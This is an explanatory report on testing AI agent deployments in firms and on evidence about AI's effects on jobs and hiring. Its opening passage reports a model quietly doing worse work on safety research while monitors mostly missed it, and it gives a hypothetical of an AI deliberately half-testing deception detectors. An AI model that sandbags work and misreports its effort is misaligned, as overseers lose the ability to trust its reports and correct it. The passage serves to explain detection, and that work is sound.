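OpenAI reported that same month that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the systems monitoring it had mostly missed this. Most methods for checking AI's work are designed to catch accidental mistakes. They work much less well if the AI deliberately does worse work on one kind of task and good work on the rest, because its average results will still look fine.

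This kind of failure is especially hard to spot in research. If an agent refuses a valid refund, a reviewer can find the wrong decision. But suppose a laboratory asks an AI to test 20 ways of detecting deception in other models, and it tries eight of them with little effort and reports that none looks promising. Every sentence in the report could be true, and a reviewer would have to redo some of the work to discover that a better effort would have succeeded. Planting errors to test reviewers wouldn't help much, because it measures whether they notice wrong answers rather than missing effort.

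Replacing the reviewer with AI too could make this worse, because another copy of the same model may put less effort into the same tasks. A different model is a better choice, although it might have learned similar habits. A laboratory can also give the AI equally difficult tasks with different stated purposes and compare the results, or have its own researchers redo a random sample of the AI's projects. The last check works only while the laboratory still employs people who can do the research.

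## Testing a deployment before changing the workforce

A firm can switch off an AI agent in minutes, but it may need months to replace an experienced employee it has dismissed. It therefore makes sense to test the AI first and decide on staffing last. The firm can do this in five stages, each of which can reveal a failure that the earlier ones would miss:

| Stage | What the firm does | Failure it can reveal |
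|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Measures the work before the AI arrives | The problem is smaller than managers thought, or was already shrinking |
| Shadow mode | Runs the AI on real cases without using its answers | The AI fails on the firm's own data |
| Randomized pilot | Uses the AI on real cases chosen by chance | Customers dislike it, or checking uses up the time saved |
| Expansion | Adds one type of case at a time | The AI does well on easy cases and badly on harder ones |
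| Staffing | Changes the number of employees or their duties | Too few people remain to check the AI or replace it |

Governments recommend similar steps. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises public bodies to collect baseline data, then run a small test and a pilot before full use. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, recommends introducing agents gradually, for example by starting with experienced users or low-risk systems.

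### Measuring the work before the AI arrives

The baseline should cover time per case, errors, repeat contacts, customer ratings and staff turnover, with separate figures for each type of case. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a test of AI sales agents on 100 websites, collected two months of data from every site before any of them had an agent.

A baseline helps a firm judge a supplier's promises. Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot, which drafts doctors' notes, saved an average of five minutes per patient visit. According to Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, a study of 99 clinicians found that they spent 5.3 minutes per patient on documentation without it and 4.5 minutes with it. A clinic that had measured the 5.3 minutes beforehand would have known that it couldn't save five of them. (The advertised figure may have included other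 work.)

Asking staff afterwards is a poor substitute for measuring the effects. In another study that Lobentanzer describes, 86.5% of 252 physicians thought an AI note-taker had cut their documentation time, but their impressions had no clear relationship with the measured changes. METR's programmers also misjudged AI's effect on their work, and executives tend to overestimate what AI has done for their firms.

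### Running the AI in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the AI works on real cases as they come in, but staff handle them as usual and don't see its answers. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper, describes testing an AI model this way to predict which infants had a blocked kidney. On past data, the model had a 90% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with a blockage than to one without. On new patients this fell to 50%, the same as guessing, but doctors hadn't seen the predictions and so couldn't act on them. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the figure was 85–91%.

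On a support desk, shadow mode can reveal missing records and cases that the agent would escalate unnecessarily. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) adds that shadow mode can also reveal corrections that employees make without anyone noticing. The firm should log each step the agent takes, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends, so that it can trace a wrong answer to its source. It should also grade the human answers, because when the agent and an employee disagree, the employee may be wrong.

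Shadow mode works less well for conversations. A customer's second message depends on the reply to the first, so the firm can test the agent's opening reply but not the rest of the chat. The firm also can't learn whether customers would dislike the agent, which was the main problem on Taobao. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance on running shadow mode in health care, even though it is fairly common there.

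### Should the pilot randomize workers, cases or teams?

In a pilot, the AI's answers reach real customers. The simplest design is to randomize workers, as Alibaba did, but it needs a lot of them. The British guidance suggests an alternative for an office with only 12 grant officers. Each day for 20 days, a random half of them would use the AI. That makes 120 officer-days with AI and 120 without. (The guidance says 60 of each, which seems to be a slip.)

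The firm could also randomize individual cases, so that every employee handles some with AI and some without. It can then compare each worker with themselves, but according to the guidance, switching back and forth may confuse people and change how they work.

Randomizing cases can also hide spillovers. On Taobao, workers who supervised the agent did better in their other chats. Alibaba could see this because it randomized workers. If it had randomized chats, the same workers would have handled both groups, and any improvement in their attention would have raised the results of both. The trial would have shown that the agent annoyed customers, but not that supervising it improved workers' other chats.

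A shared queue causes a similar problem even when the firm randomizes workers. Suppose half the workers on a desk get an assistant and work faster. The queue gets shorter for everyone, so the other half's customers are happier too, and the comparison understates the benefit. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) reports that Netflix had this problem when it tested whether limiting the data rate of its videos would reduce network congestion. Limiting the rate did reduce congestion, but the test showed no reduction because limited and unlimited videos traveled through the same queues.

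Spillovers can also exaggerate a benefit. If workers with the assistant pick the quick cases, their colleagues get the slow ones, and the assistant looks better than it is.

One solution is to randomize whole teams that have separate queues. *Parallel Group- or Cluster-Randomized Trials*, from the US National Institutes of Health, recommends randomizing groups when a treatment would otherwise spread from one person to another. It says health studies often need 8–12 groups on each side of the comparison, which is more teams than most firms have.

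A firm with a single desk can instead randomly switch the AI on or off for everyone in each block of time, such as a day or a week. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes two problems with this design. Effects can carry over between blocks, as when a fast Monday leaves a shorter backlog on Tuesday. People can also act in anticipation of the next block, perhaps by saving difficult cases until the AI is back. Longer blocks reduce both problems but leave fewer blocks to compare.

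A pilot can also compare different kinds of deployment, which the Taobao trials did not do. On 20 of the websites in *Selling in the Wild*, the experiment was designed to give 30% of visitors during staffed hours a human chat, 60% a chat with one of two AI agents, and 10% no agent. A support desk could use the same approach to compare people working alone, people with an AI assistant, and a supervised AI agent.

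### The effect of access and the effect of use

As on Taobao, the average effect of giving workers an assistant can be much smaller than the effect on those who use it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half of the 7,137 workers, chosen at random, got access. Access cut the time they spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. The estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week for workers whom access led to use Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

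By the same calculation as for the Taobao assistant, access turned about 36% of workers into regular users (1.3 ÷ 3.6). The 3.6 hours is probably somewhat too high, because it counts any time that occasional users saved as time saved by regular users.

The 3.6-hour figure is useful mainly for deciding whether to train people to use the tool more. Neither figure measures productivity, since people who spend less time on email don't necessarily get more done.

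Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, so a firm shouldn't assume that giving its workers access will have the same effect as it did elsewhere. Comparing keen users with colleagues who ignore the tool would bring back the selection problem.

### How many cases does a pilot need?

Suppose employees get 4% of cases wrong and the firm hopes that AI will cut this to 3%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of cases needed in each arm:

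*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). With error rates of 4% and 3%, the firm needs about 5,300 cases per arm.

That is enough only if the cases are independent. Cases aren't independent if the firm randomizes workers, because some workers make more mistakes than others. With *m* cases per worker and a correlation of *r* between cases handled by the same worker, the firm must multiply the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For 100 cases per worker and a correlation of 0.02, this is 1 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.98, so the firm needs about 15,800 cases, or 158 workers, per arm.

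Collecting more cases from each worker helps little. With 1,000 cases per worker, the firm still needs 112 workers per arm, and collecting even more cases can't reduce that number below 106 (5,300 × 0.02). A desk with 100 employees therefore can't run this test by simply randomizing workers, although adjusting for each worker's baseline error rate would help.

The firm could randomize cases instead. If AI helps every worker about equally and spillovers are small, 53 workers who each handle 100 cases with AI and 100 without would be enough. Or the firm could settle for detecting a larger improvement. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140 cases per arm, or 34 workers with 100 cases each.

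Somebody also has to grade the cases. At three minutes each, grading both arms takes about 530 hours if the firm randomizes cases and 1,580 hours if it randomizes workers.

A small pilot that finds no clear difference between people and AI doesn't show that the AI is safe. If each gets 3% of 500 independent cases wrong, the AI's true error rate could still be about two percentage points higher than people's. A firm that mainly wants to avoid doing worse should decide before the pilot how much worse it would accept, as researchers did in the Swedish mammography trial.

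### Counting the cost of each case

Lobentanzer argues that firms should deduct the cost of human oversight from the expected benefits of AI. A firm can start with the labor saved per case, then subtract AI fees, review, rework and the expected harm from undetected errors.

In an invented example, a case takes an employee six minutes, which costs $3, and employees get 3% of cases wrong. Each error that reaches a customer costs $40, including the customer's own losses. The firm can choose between:

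- an assistant that costs 10 cents per case, saves 15% of the employee's time and cuts errors to 2%
- a supervised agent that costs 50 cents and gets 6% of cases wrong, with a supervisor who spends one minute on each case, catches half the errors and takes eight minutes to repair each one
- the same agent without a supervisor

| Per case | Assistant | Supervised agent | Unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
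| Labor saved | $0.45 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| AI fees | −$0.10 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Review | included in labor | −$0.50 | none |
| Rework | included in labor | −$0.12 | none |
| Change in harm from missed errors | +$0.40 | none | −$1.20 |
| Net saving | $0.75 | $1.88 | $1.30 |

The supervised agent is best here, but the ranking depends on how much a missed error costs. If it costs less than about $21, the unsupervised agent is best, because the supervisor costs more than the errors they prevent. If it costs more than about $153, the assistant is best, because it makes the fewest errors.

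The share of errors that the supervisor catches can also reverse the ranking. When each error costs $40, supervising the agent is worthwhile only if the supervisor catches more than about 23% of errors. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, so a firm can't assume its supervisor will catch enough errors.

The labor saved is worth $3 only if the firm cuts staff or gives them other work to do. Otherwise, neither the time saved nor the time spent on review changes its costs. The firm then gains 30 cents per case with the assistant, because it prevents errors, but loses 50 cents with the supervised agent and $1.70 with the unsupervised agent. The firm may be tempted to cut jobs early to make these figures look better, but doing so may make the deployment expensive to reverse.

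### Measures that expose common mistakes

Averages can hide a lot, so the firm should look at several measures together:

| Measure | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| Results by worker skill | Beginners improve while the best workers get worse |
| Results by case type | The AI looks good only because it gets the easy cases |
| Repeat contacts as well as ratings | Customers like the answer but still have the problem |
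| Reviewer catch rate | Reviewers approve errors without noticing them |
| Total hours worked | Employees do the remaining work in the evening |
| Staff turnover | Experienced people leave because the job has got worse |

Alibaba's assistant raised ratings without reducing repeat contacts. In the study of DAX Copilot, clinicians spent less time per patient on documentation but more time on records after hours, so some of the work may simply have moved outside regular hours.

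Lobentanzer also reports that AI note-takers saved time mainly for physicians who had been slow at documentation and saved hardly any for those who were already efficient. A pilot just large enough to measure an average effect is too small to compare such groups reliably. If half the workers are experienced and half aren't, detecting a difference between the effects on the two groups takes about four times as many cases as detecting an average effect of the same size.

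IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take, because low figures may mean that they are approving everything. Overrides also become rarer when the AI improves, but the firm can tell the difference by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them. Turnover is harder to interpret in a short pilot. If 2% of staff leave each month, a group of 50 will lose about three people in three months, so the firm will learn more from asking them why they left than from the turnover rate.

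An equal share of rejections overturned on appeal can hide a difference in the number of mistakes. In the British guidance's invented example, grant officers with AI reject 10% of 20,000 applications, while those without it reject 5% of the same number. Applicants overturn the same share of rejections in both groups, and the guidance wrongly concludes that the AI didn't lead to more rejections of legitimate applications. The officers with AI make twice as many rejections, so they also make twice as many mistakes. If 5% of rejections are overturned, that is 100 with AI and 50 without.

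### Expanding to new types of cases

Each new type of case needs its own test, because an AI system that handles password resets well may not handle disputed refunds well. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells automation software, did this with its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

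The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the problem and suggests a solution, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. This division of work seems sensible, but IMDA gives no error rates to show how well it has worked.

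As the firm expands its use of the AI, it should keep sending a small random share of suitable cases to people so that it can still compare the two when products or customers change. Wang and colleagues report that Alibaba gave its agent to all workers the day after the August 2024 trial ended. This left the company without a control group before it could know how many customers from the trial's last week would come back within seven days.

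### When to stop, and how to go back

The firm should write its stop rule before the pilot, when nobody has a result to defend. Suppose it grades 200 random cases a week and expects 3% of them, or six, to be wrong. It could pause the AI whenever it finds 12 or more errors in a week. If the true error rate is still 3%, this will cause about one false alarm a year. If the rate doubles to 6%, the rule will have a slightly better than 50% chance of catching the increase in the first week and a nearly 80% chance within two weeks.

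If the AI makes a single serious mistake, such as sending one customer's data to another, the firm should immediately stop using it for that type of case. IMDA recommends matching the response to the danger, from a scheduled review for minor alerts to shutting down the agent and using a fallback after a catastrophic failure. The firm should also set the length of the pilot in advance. If it checks every week and stops as soon as the AI looks successful, it will sometimes mistake a lucky week for a real improvement.

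*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text on AI that controls systems such as networks, recommends full deployment only after engineers have tested switching back to the old system. A support desk could test this by turning off its AI agent for an afternoon and measuring how long customers wait. It also needs to keep its old tools so that it can switch back. Dayos retired its previous ticketing system within 45 days, which saved $121,000 a year in license fees but presumably made switching back harder.

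### Testing a smaller team before cutting jobs

A pilot's results apply only to the staffing level it was run with. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) studies programs in which people sometimes need help from a limited number of staff, such as a service in Kenya that contacts tuberculosis patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. In its model, adding patients without adding staff eventually makes the program less effective, because patients wait longer for help. An AI agent that hands difficult chats to people could have the same problem if the firm expands the agent's use and cuts the support team at the same time.

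The firm can test a smaller team without dismissing anyone. If it is considering a cut from 15 reviewers to five, it can give the other ten different work for two months and measure how many planted errors the five catch and how long customers wait when the agent hands over a chat. If the results are bad, the ten can return to reviewing the next day.

If the results are good, the firm can reduce the team by not replacing people who leave. A desk of 100 people with 24% annual turnover loses about two a month, or 12 in six months. The firm can start hiring again at any point. At $5,000 per employee per month, this costs about $210,000 more than dismissing 12 people at the start. The firm can weigh that against severance pay and the cost of recruiting and training new people if it cuts too many.

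## What AI adoption has done to jobs and hiring

A firm can shrink a team without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. But it then has fewer openings, which makes a first job harder to find. American payroll records show this pattern since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in the occupations where AI can do the most. It is still uncertain how much of the pattern AI caused.

### Fewer openings for young workers

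*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and a revision a year later extended its findings to June 2026. Its main sample covers firms that ADP served in every month from January 2021, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any one time.

The researchers ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into fifths. Exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while construction is not.

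The records show no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

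The 19% shortfall compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with their employment in other occupations, so it isn't the share of their jobs that AI destroyed. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes an electrician instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the other, and the shortfall counts the move twice. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2%, which is still a poor result because employment grew in every older age group.

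Employers produced the gap mainly by hiring less. The share of young workers who resigned or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in others, but hiring rates diverged. Base pay followed a similar trend in more and less exposed jobs, although the records exclude bonuses, overtime and company shares.

### How much of this did AI cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect, but they did test several other explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so the technology industry's hiring slump doesn't fully explain it. It also remains when they adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates and how easily people can do it from home. The fall was steepest in the states that use Claude most, at about 19% for young workers in the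 most exposed fifth.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Before adjustment, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points and weakens the statistical evidence for it. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the difference from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 points could be due to chance.

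Whether to make this adjustment depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic damaged their education, the smaller figure is better because it excludes harm that AI didn't cause. But if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The effects of education and AI exposure are difficult to separate, since no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Education probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the most exposed jobs still declined while the least exposed grew.

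Some of the decline also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young workers' employment in them had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier gain by about November 2022. The other 17 came later and fit an effect of AI better than a return to normal. Still, whatever was already reducing employment in these jobs in 2021 may have continued after 2022.

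The sample also differs from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points at ADP's firms but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) and differ mostly for education, health and public administration. Some young people may also have found work at firms outside the sample. The evidence of a decline is therefore fairly good for office-based industries, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

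Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize their revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). They report that their estimates comparing jobs within the same firm became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data. They don't regard any single study as "definitive evidence".

### Where people use AI to automate

An occupation can be highly exposed to AI because AI replaces its workers or because it helps them. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic builds by matching people's conversations with Claude to the tasks that make up each occupation. Claude then classifies each use as "automative", "augmentative" or neither. For example, telling Claude to write a whole program would count as automative, while revising a draft with it over several rounds would count as augmentative.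 The researchers call augmentative uses "complementary", to avoid confusion with economists' narrower term "labor-augmenting".

They then estimated how employment growth differed between occupations with more and less of each kind of use. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, that goes with one standard deviation more of that use:

| Age | More automating use | More complementary use |
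|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 (could be chance) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 (could be chance) |
| 31–34 | −1.7 (could be chance) | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| 35–40 | −1.4 (could be chance) | +0.4 (could be chance) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 (could be chance) | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 (could be chance) | +1.5 (borderline) |

These figures use the March 2025 edition of the index. Editions from September 2025 to April 2026 give similar results, with −8.4 points for automating use among the youngest workers and +2.4 points for complementary use among those aged 41 to 49.

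Using AI to automate work is associated with much lower employment among young workers and little difference among older workers. Using it to complement workers is associated with slightly higher employment among people over 40, but there is no good evidence that it helps young workers. The estimate for young workers is small and positive with the older edition of the index, and small and negative with the newer ones.

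One possible reason is that junior employees rely mostly on what they have learned from books and courses, which AI has also learned, while senior employees know things that nobody has written down. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on formal knowledge. But that link is no longer statistically clear after adjusting for education, so this explanation is more of a hypothesis than a finding.

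The index scores occupations, so every firm that employs programmers gets the same score for them, whether it gives them AI assistants or hands their work to agents. People outside an occupation also affect its score, because a student who asks Claude for code counts toward programming. A firm therefore can't judge its own prospects from the table.

### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Studies of individual firms mostly find small changes in total employment, although a few find larger ones in junior jobs.

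*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), covers more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. To get around the selection problem, it predicts each European firm's adoption from the adoption rate among similar American firms. A German manufacturer's good year can't change how many American manufacturers have adopted AI, so it shouldn't affect the prediction. By this method, AI raised output per worker by 4% and had no short-run effect on employment. Wages were also higher at firms that adopted AI. The results could still be biased if a boom in one industry led firms on both continents to adopt AI and also made them more productive.

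In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives believed that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. But their estimates of AI's effects on revenue and on the number of employees imply that it raised revenue per worker by only 0.6%.

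Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is lagging behind real improvements. They point out that the executives expected a 1.8% gain in revenue per worker in 2026, the same as the improvement they thought they had already made. That is possible, but the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, who may have overestimated AI, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Competition could also explain the gap, if firms produced more per worker but had to charge less for it.

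The executives reported that AI had almost no effect on total employment in 2025. For 2026, they expected it to reduce employment by about 0.4% across the economy, or roughly 500,000 jobs, with a plausible range of 78,000 to 925,000. Companies with at least 500 employees expected to cut 0.7% of their staff, while smaller ones expected slight growth. The expected losses were mostly in routine clerical work.

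Yotzov and co-authors surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia at about the same time and, according to Baslandze and colleagues, also found only small past changes in employment and productivity. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found small effects on workers in Denmark despite widespread use of AI. Their study came out before agents were common, so it is mainly evidence about chatbots and assistants.

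Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, found a somewhat larger effect at listed companies. They searched transcripts of earnings calls and counted a company as an adopter once it had described using AI two quarters in a row. They then matched 1,296 adopters with companies that never met this definition but were in the same sector and similar in size, profitability and past growth. After ChatGPT's release, employment at the adopters grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than at the matched companies.

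Rice and Guerrini take this as a sign that AI has begun to replace labor, since they found no clear effect before ChatGPT. But their estimate for that earlier period was also negative, at 0.3 points a year, and the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect changed. Executives who already plan to hire less may also talk more about AI, because it is a more appealing explanation to investors than weak demand.

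### Which jobs do adopting firms stop filling?

Total employment figures can hide changes in junior employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms. This supports the payroll study with different data and a measure of what firms did. However, a firm that creates such a job is probably reorganizing in other ways, and some of those changes could affect juniors most.

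Agents may affect hiring more than AI in general does. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of AI models, to measure how each listed company's share price moved in weeks when agent use on OpenRouter grew quickly. They then checked whether companies whose shares moved more closely with agent use went on to advertise fewer jobs.

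A company one standard deviation higher on this measure had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. In the six months after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, the difference was 4.7%, concentrated in non-senior jobs. A similar measure covering all kinds of AI use didn't predict fewer advertisements once the researchers accounted for agents.

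This fits the idea that supervised agents replace junior work in a way that assistants don't. But the measure reflects what investors seem to believe about a company, which may not use agents at all. Advertisements are also an imperfect guide to hiring, since a firm can fill several jobs with one advertisement or post several and hire no one.

Freelancers don't appear in payroll data, so studies based on it would miss any work that firms take away from them. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, looked for this in payments by customers of Ramp, a US provider of corporate cards and expense software. The data run from mid-2021 to late 2025 and cover spending on AI providers and on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. Firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT later cut that spending and bought more AI. For every dollar they cut from freelance spending, they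 spent about three cents more on AI.

That is fairly direct evidence of substitution, but it doesn't mean AI did a dollar's work for three cents. Employees with AI assistants may have taken over some of the work, and firms may have dropped some of it.

### A company study that finds more hiring

Stevens, who works at Ramp, also contributed to a study with the opposite message. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked payments by 21,559 firms to employment data from Revelio Labs, which collects people's online professional profiles. Firms that spent heavily on AI, about $34 per employee per month on average, had 10% more staff and 12% more entry-level staff over the next two years than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. Firms that spent about $3 per employee per month saw no clear change.

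Ramp produced this research and has a commercial interest in firms that grow and spend. Its payment records are still valuable because they show when a firm started paying for AI, so the researchers don't have to rely on what managers say. Comparing adopters with later adopters is also much better than comparing them with firms that never adopt, because those firms were growing more slowly all along.

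It probably doesn't show that AI caused the hiring. The heavy spenders averaged 27 employees, so 10% is fewer than three people. At the firms' average salary of about $126,000, they would cost more than $300,000 a year, while the AI cost about $11,000. AI could pay for itself that well at a few firms, but a simpler explanation is that many had just raised money or won customers, and bought software and hired people at the same time. About a third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of the other firms. In three of the 11 months tested before adoption, the heavy spenders' employment already differed measurably from that of the later adopters.

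### How the findings can all be true

Much of the apparent disagreement about AI's effect on jobs comes from counting different things. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. An 11% fall in those jobs is at most 0.6% of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11), spread over more than three years. Executives thinking about total headcount would hardly notice a fall that small, even though it matters a great deal to young people looking for work.

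Comparing firms can also give a different answer from counting jobs across an industry. Suppose an industry has two firms with 100 employees each. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 employees, while its rival shrinks to 80. The adopter did much better than its rival, but the industry now has 190 jobs instead of 200. An adopter's growth therefore can't show that AI creates jobs overall unless the study also counts the jobs lost at its competitors.

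Exposure also differs from adoption. An exposure score measures what AI could do in an occupation, so it is the same whether a firm has never bought AI or runs on agents. Studies of adoption avoid this problem but need a definition of adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 about 18% of American firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Kharazian and colleagues report that a survey of senior American executives put the share of firms at 78%, and that the four-country survey by Yotzov and co-authors put it at 69%.

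Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because of how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any business function", according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Surveys also find less AI use when they give a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. The way a study measures adoption can distort its results on jobs. If a firm's employees use free chatbots, a study that identifies adopters by their payments for AI will treat the firm as a non-adopter, and any effect of AI there will make adopters and non-adopters look more alike.

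### Do firms that support workers do better than firms that replace them?

None of these studies compares the performance of firms that augmented their workers with that of firms that replaced them, though three come close.

The Census Bureau asked firms what they use AI for, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 117,000 responses from November 2025 to early 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to support people in their tasks. Another 25% combined this with replacing tasks, creating new ones, or both. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Two percent of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. About one in ten of the businesses contacted responded, so the figures could be biased if AI users were more or less likely than other firms to answer.

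The 66% figure is weak evidence about jobs, because a firm that gives its support staff an AI assistant and then needs 20 fewer people would presumably still say that AI supports tasks. The statistical analysis in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* is more useful. Firms that used AI in more business functions, and firms that invested more in it, reported better business performance but were also more likely to report job reductions. Firms whose workers used AI for more kinds of tasks also reported better performance, but this had no clear link to job reductions once the researchers accounted for the other two factors.

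AI used in individual workers' tasks seems to put fewer jobs at risk than AI that a firm builds into its operations. Both are associated with better performance, with no clear difference between them. These are correlations, and successful firms may have more money to spend on AI.

In a survey of about 5,000 euro-area firms, European Central Bank economists Lebastard and Sondermann (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) found that frequent users of AI were about 4% more likely than other firms to be adding staff. Firms that used AI for research and innovation accounted for the growth. Unsurprisingly, firms that used it to cut labor costs hired less and laid off more people, but only 15% of AI users gave this as a reason. The comparison doesn't show which of these two groups earned more or served its customers better.

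Baslandze and colleagues compared firms that invested in AI by their reasons for investing. In 2025, revenue per worker grew 0.8 percentage points more at firms for which better products were a very important reason than at the others. The difference was the same for reaching or serving customers better, but only 0.2 points for cutting labor costs, which could be due to chance.

This is weaker support for augmentation than it appears. The true figure for cutting labor costs could be anywhere from about −0.6 to +1.0, so cost cutting might work just as well. Innovation also differs from augmentation. A firm could launch a new service that AI agents run entirely by themselves, or use AI assistants only to do the same work with fewer people.

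*Why companies that choose AI augmentation over automation may win in the long run* (Harvard Business Review, April 2026) supports the claim that augmentation pays. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center makes a similar case for strategies that focus on innovation. It is based on interviews with 30 executives about uses of AI that they believed had helped their businesses, and it didn't ask about costs, savings or revenue. Such interviews can show how a strategy is supposed to work, but not whether companies that chose a different one did worse.

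A fair test would compare firms that had similar growth, profits and kinds of work before they adopted AI. It would record who does each task separately from whether the firm cut jobs, since firms can combine these choices in any way. It would then track profits, service quality and staff turnover for several years.

Agents haven't been widely used for that long. Tasks in which the AI operates other software made up 8.5% of the text that models processed through OpenRouter in September 2025 and 77% a year later, according to Borri and colleagues. A firm that replaced a team with agents at the start of 2026 has had less than a year to find out whether it saved money, lost customers or ran short of experienced staff. The claim about the long run may be right, particularly for firms with new services to sell, but no long-run evidence supports it yet.

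## Companies that cut staff for AI, and those that reversed

Company cases show what happened after a staffing decision in more detail than payroll data can, but most of the information comes from executives talking to investors or reporters. Some of the best-known stories have also changed a lot in the retelling. The table shows four of them.

| Company | Work that AI took over | What happened to staff | What the company did next |
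|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Some quality checks | Experienced engineers left, for reasons Ford hasn't made clear | Hired or promoted about 350 veterans and kept the AI |
| Klarna | Two-thirds of customer service chats, later 80% | The company stopped replacing most people who left | Added a few freelance agents and expanded the AI |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Some customer phone calls | The bank announced 45 job cuts | Withdrew the cuts within weeks and apologized |
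| IBM | Routine HR questions | AI replaced a few hundred HR workers | Hired more people in other areas |

Of the four, only Commonwealth Bank clearly reversed job cuts that it had made because of AI.

### Ford's veteran engineers

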